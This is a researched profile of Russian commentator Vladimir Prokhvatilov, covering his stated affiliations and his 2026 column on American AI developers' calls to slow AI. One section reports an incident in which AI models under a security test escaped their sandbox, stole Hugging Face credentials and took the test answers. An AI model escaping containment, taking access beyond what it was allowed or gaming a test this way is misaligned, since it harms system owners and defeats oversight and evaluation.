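# Vladimir Prokhvatilov: Stated Affiliations and Published Commentary

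## Prokhvatilov's stated affiliations and the outlets that publish him

Vladimir Prokhvatilov (Владимир Прохватилов) is a Russian writer of opinion and analysis on public affairs (публицист). He writes for fondsk.ru, the Russian-language commentary site of the Strategic Culture Foundation (Фонд стратегической культуры). A Moscow radio station interviews a military expert of the same name, whom it describes as affiliated with the Academy of Military Sciences (Академия военных наук).

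On 16 September the foundation's site ran his column *Что стоит за призывом крупнейших американских разработчиков ИИ затормозить его развитие* (2026), about American AI companies' calls to slow the technology down. The byline gives his name without a title, rank or employer. The site also has an author page for him, *Владимир ПРОХВАТИЛОВ*. These pages show that the foundation publishes him, but evidence of his link to the Academy has to come from another source.

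### The Academy of Military Sciences

The talk radio station Govorit Moskva (Говорит Москва, "Moscow Speaking") put Prokhvatilov's views on its news pages at least three times in the summer of 2026, each time describing him in the same words, "старший научный сотрудник Академии военных наук" (a senior researcher of the Academy of Military Sciences). The items were *Военный эксперт призвал наносить «удары возмездия» по распределительным устройствам АЭС Украины* (2026), in mid-June, on which Ukrainian targets Russia should strike; *Военный эксперт призвал сократить производство атомных подводных лодок* (2026), at the end of June, on submarines and drones; and *Военный эксперт не увидел смысла в ликвидации командующего силами беспилотных систем ВСУ* (2026), in late July, on the commander of Ukraine's drone forces. All three headlines shorten the description to "military expert", a journalist's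 label that does not imply he holds any post.

In Russian research institutions, "senior researcher" is a staff grade one step above researcher. An academy elects its full members (действительный член) and corresponding members (член-корреспондент). Anyone who calls Prokhvatilov a member of the Academy is therefore making a claim that the station did not.

The three items also count as less than three pieces of evidence because they use identical wording and come from one newsroom, which may be reusing an introduction it has on file or one its guest supplied. Govorit Moskva does not cite the Academy for the title. The affiliation remains stated but unconfirmed until a staff list or publication from the Academy is found with his name on it.

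The Academy of Military Sciences is a non-governmental public organisation for military research. It registered in 1994 and was the subject of a presidential decree in 1995. Its name can be confused with those of Russia's schools for officers. In the Russian armed forces, an "academy" is normally a postgraduate school for experienced officers, according to Fandom's *Military academies in Russia*, a volunteer-written wiki. The General Staff's academy is one such school. If Prokhvatilov's title as a researcher at the Academy of Military Sciences is accurate, it does not imply that he is an officer or teaches officers.

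The Academy of Military Sciences can also be confused with the Russian Academy of Sciences, the country's national academy. The masthead of the Russian journal *Информационные войны* (2016) ("Information Wars") lists them separately, with a centre for security research at the Russian Academy of Sciences and a centre for the problems of strategic nuclear forces at the Academy of Military Sciences.

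Although the Academy is non-governmental, it has had ties to government. The fullest account of its work is an old one, the *Directory of RF Defense Related Agencies and Personnel* (2003), which FBIS, a US government service, compiled largely from the Russian press. The directory lists Makhmut Gareev, a retired General of the Army, as president, and Colonel-General Leonid Ivashov and Major-General Yuriy Kirshin as vice presidents. Gareev reported that the Academy carried out 12 major projects and more than 150 smaller studies in 2001. Its customers included the Security Council, both houses of parliament, the government and the Ministry of Defence.

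The Academy briefed the ministry and the General Staff on managing forces in local wars, on training and on how to man the army. It also sent the Security Council and the ministry an alternative draft of Russia's military doctrine. This account comes from the Academy's president, who gave it to the army newspaper *Krasnaya Zvezda*, and it doesn't show how much of the work anyone used.

Gareev also counted about 470 articles in the mass media that year. Writing for the public was evidently part of the Academy's work, so it would not be unusual for a researcher there to comment in the press.

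Valery Gerasimov, chief of the General Staff, gave annual speeches to the Academy and often used them to appeal to it for new ideas, according to Eurasia Daily Monitor's *Russian Military Science Promotes Innovation in Future Warfare*. State organs have also commissioned work from the Academy, but these ties do not make a senior researcher there an official spokesman. Prokhvatilov does not sound like one on the radio either. In the submarine item, he told Govorit Moskva that Russia was for the moment losing to Ukraine, and that the money for one giant nuclear submarine would buy a million small attack drones.

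The fondsk.ru columnist and the Govorit Moskva radio guest are probably the same man, but this is an inference from an uncommon surname, the same first name and a shared interest in technology and American strategy. The fondsk.ru byline does not mention the Academy, and Govorit Moskva introduces its guest without mentioning the foundation. Strictly, the Academy title belongs to the radio guest, and attaching it to the columns would wrongly suggest that the foundation had printed it there.

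### The Strategic Culture Foundation

The foundation's site covers politics broadly rather than specialising in military affairs. Its menu includes the Balkans, the Caucasus, Central Asia, energy, Orthodoxy, "colonialism yesterday and today" and the conflict in Ukraine, with a separate heading for defence and security. The site also has an opinion section, but the foundation filed Prokhvatilov's September column under economics, a heading that does not identify it as commentary.

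The US State Department discussed the foundation in a 2020 report on Russian disinformation, and the US Treasury sanctioned it in 2021. These actions concern the organisation and are a reason to read what it publishes with its interests in mind. They are not evidence of who directs or pays any particular contributor, and they support no conclusions about Prokhvatilov.

His position there is less clear than the word "columnist" suggests. His byline would look the same whether he was an outside contributor or had a staff job, a contract or a seat on the editorial board.

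### How long he has written, and where else he appears

The only firm date for Prokhvatilov's writing at fondsk.ru comes from his column of 16 September 2026. When he began writing there and how often he contributes are not established. His author page does not help much, because a site's software can generate such a page from a single article. He can safely be called a "contributor". He may well be a "long-standing columnist", but that description would need an earlier dated column as evidence.

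The other outlet that can be named is Govorit Moskva, which quotes Prokhvatilov as a source but does not publish him as an author. The station's journalists write the items and choose the headlines, so the order and emphasis are theirs. In the headline of the June item on Ukrainian targets, he calls for "retaliation strikes" on the switchgear of nuclear power plants. He does make that call in his quoted answer, but only after saying that strikes on cities achieve nothing except an understandable reaction from the people who live there, and then proposing bridges and a rail tunnel as targets.

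## What his columns argue about AI, military technology and information warfare

In the title of his column of 16 September 2026, Prokhvatilov asks what lies behind the call by the largest American AI developers to put the brakes on AI. He opens by reporting who made the call, who objected and what prompted it, without answering the question. Nearly all the opinions in this opening are those of the people he writes about.

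In Prokhvatilov's account, the idea came from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In an essay published on his personal website on 12 September, as Prokhvatilov summarises it, Amodei argued that developers should pause making frontier models (the most capable of their time) more powerful, to allow time to build ways of controlling the risks. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI supported the idea, and President Donald Trump criticised it.

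Prokhvatilov quotes Amodei at length on how AI, used well, could raise humanity up as earlier technologies did. Amodei also warns that people could lose control of AI systems, that attackers could use them for cyberattacks or bioterrorism, and that the economy could be seriously disrupted. Commercial competition could make all of this worse. Amodei wants independent monitoring of AI models and of how developers improve them, rules drawn up within the industry, and global limits. Companies could start writing rules on their own, but global limits need governments, so Trump's opposition matters most there.

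Prokhvatilov makes no recommendation of his own in this opening, so it is not evidence that he wants or opposes a pause.

### Slowing down or pausing

Prokhvatilov describes the proposal as "затормозить" (to brake) in his title, "замедлить темпы" (to slow the pace) in his first sentence, and "сделать паузу" (to pause) in his summary of Amodei's essay. A developer that slows down still builds stronger models, only later, while one that pauses stops for a time. The web address of Amodei's essay contains the words "we must pace the frontier". Pacing is closer to slowing, so "pause" may overstate what Amodei asked for.

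On 7 December, the business news agency PRIME (ПРАЙМ) reported in *США не должны приостанавливать работу над ИИ, заявил глава Anthropic* (2026) that Amodei thinks American developers should not suspend their work unless China does the same. Prokhvatilov's summary does not include this condition. Amodei may have added it after September, in which case Prokhvatilov left nothing out, but the summary is no longer a reliable guide to Amodei's position.

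Prokhvatilov himself judges that Amodei "effectively repeated" (фактически повторил) an idea Anthropic had put forward in June. If he means the essay and policy framework that Amodei released that month, this is about half right. In the essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the sentient tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello. He argued that AI moves much faster, since in four years models had gone from barely managing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. The September proposal, as Prokhvatilov reports it, starts from the same mismatch in speed.

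In June, though, the proposed remedies were meant to help government catch up with AI, rather than pause AI until it did. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), Amodei wanted Trump's executive order on AI to go further and require testing for these risks: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research and development. He thought more aggressive regulation might be needed later if AI systems became more of a threat. Anthropic also proposed wage insurance and a larger social safety net to deal with economic disruption.

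Axios expected the June proposals to revive accusations that Anthropic wanted strict rules to lock in its own dominance and that its frightening scenarios were a marketing ploy. Either accusation would fit a headline asking what "lies behind" a call for restraint, but Prokhvatilov makes neither in his opening, and the headline is not enough to attribute one to him.

### Trump's objection

Other Russian outlets support the outline of the story. On 14 September, two days before the column, Tatyana Melnikova wrote in her Izvestia press digest that OpenAI and Anthropic developers were calling for a slowdown because of threats to humanity. The same day, Kommersant reported that Trump had come out against the slowdown that the heads of American AI corporations were urging. Prokhvatilov is less precise when he calls Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI the three largest American AI companies. Google also builds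 frontier models and seems to belong in the top three by any measure.

Prokhvatilov's opening also leaves out Trump's reason for opposing limits. According to Kommersant, Trump feared China and rejected the industry's warnings about the destruction of humanity. His priority was keeping the lead, because he thought whoever won the AI race would win in everything else too. Izvestia reported that the Chinese authorities also opposed limits and that both governments feared losing a strategic advantage.

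The column's subtitle says that Trump is against the idea for now but everything may change. If he objects because of China, an arrangement with China would remove much of the objection. On 27 September, eleven days after the column, Ksenia Makushnikova reported in Izvestia that the United States and China were trying to agree on ways to control AI jointly. This somewhat supports the subtitle, but such talks are not a decision to slow down, and they do not show that Trump had changed his mind. "Everything may change" is also too vague to be much of a forecast, since it sets no date and does not specify what would count as a change.

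### The incidents with AI agents

Prokhvatilov writes that recent incidents with autonomous AI agents, programs that carry out many-step tasks without a person directing each step, were part of the occasion for Amodei's call. He discusses Anthropic's models first. His Russian word for "occasion", "повод", means what sets something off, as distinct from its underlying cause, so the incidents can explain the timing of the call without answering the question in his title.

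He probably means the events of July, which another contributor, Valentin Katasonov, had described on the foundation's site on 5 August. On 16 July Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share AI models, reported that autonomous agents had broken into part of its systems. Five days later OpenAI acknowledged that the agents were its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger, unreleased one.

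OpenAI had been running the two models on ExploitGym, a test of how well AI can find security flaws, in a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) with no internet access. According to Katasonov, the models found a previously unknown flaw in OpenAI's internal system and used it to reach the internet. They then went to Hugging Face because it held the test answers, stole login credentials and took the answers from its database. Anthropic also made admissions on 30 July, which Katasonov links to sandbox tests of Claude.

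If these are the incidents Prokhvatilov means, they did not prompt Amodei's concern about loss of control, since he was already asking for mandatory tests for it in June, before Hugging Face reported the break-in. The July events may have made his case more urgent or more persuasive.

Katasonov, not Prokhvatilov, explained the industry's motives by arguing that American AI corporations would be left "without trousers" if the public stopped trusting AI. Their columns are easy to confuse because they appeared on the same site six weeks apart and cover much the same ground.

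### Military technology and information warfare

The September column is about company policy and comes closest to military matters in Amodei's warning about cyberattacks and bioterrorism. Prokhvatilov cites break-ins by AI agents as a reason for caution about AI and does not present them as one state's attack on another. The break-ins resemble one part of information warfare (the use of information, media and computer networks against an opponent), but they do not show how he defines the term or whether he includes psychological influence in it, as Russian writers often do.

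He has been much more willing to make recommendations about weapons, but he has made them in radio interviews. In his clearest argument, he proposed trading one giant nuclear submarine for a million small attack drones. If the submarine cost a billion dollars, each drone could cost no more than a thousand, with nothing left over for operators or training. The harder problem is that small attack drones cannot replace a submarine in patrolling an ocean or carrying ballistic missiles. They could still be the better purchase for the war in Ukraine, which he had in mind.
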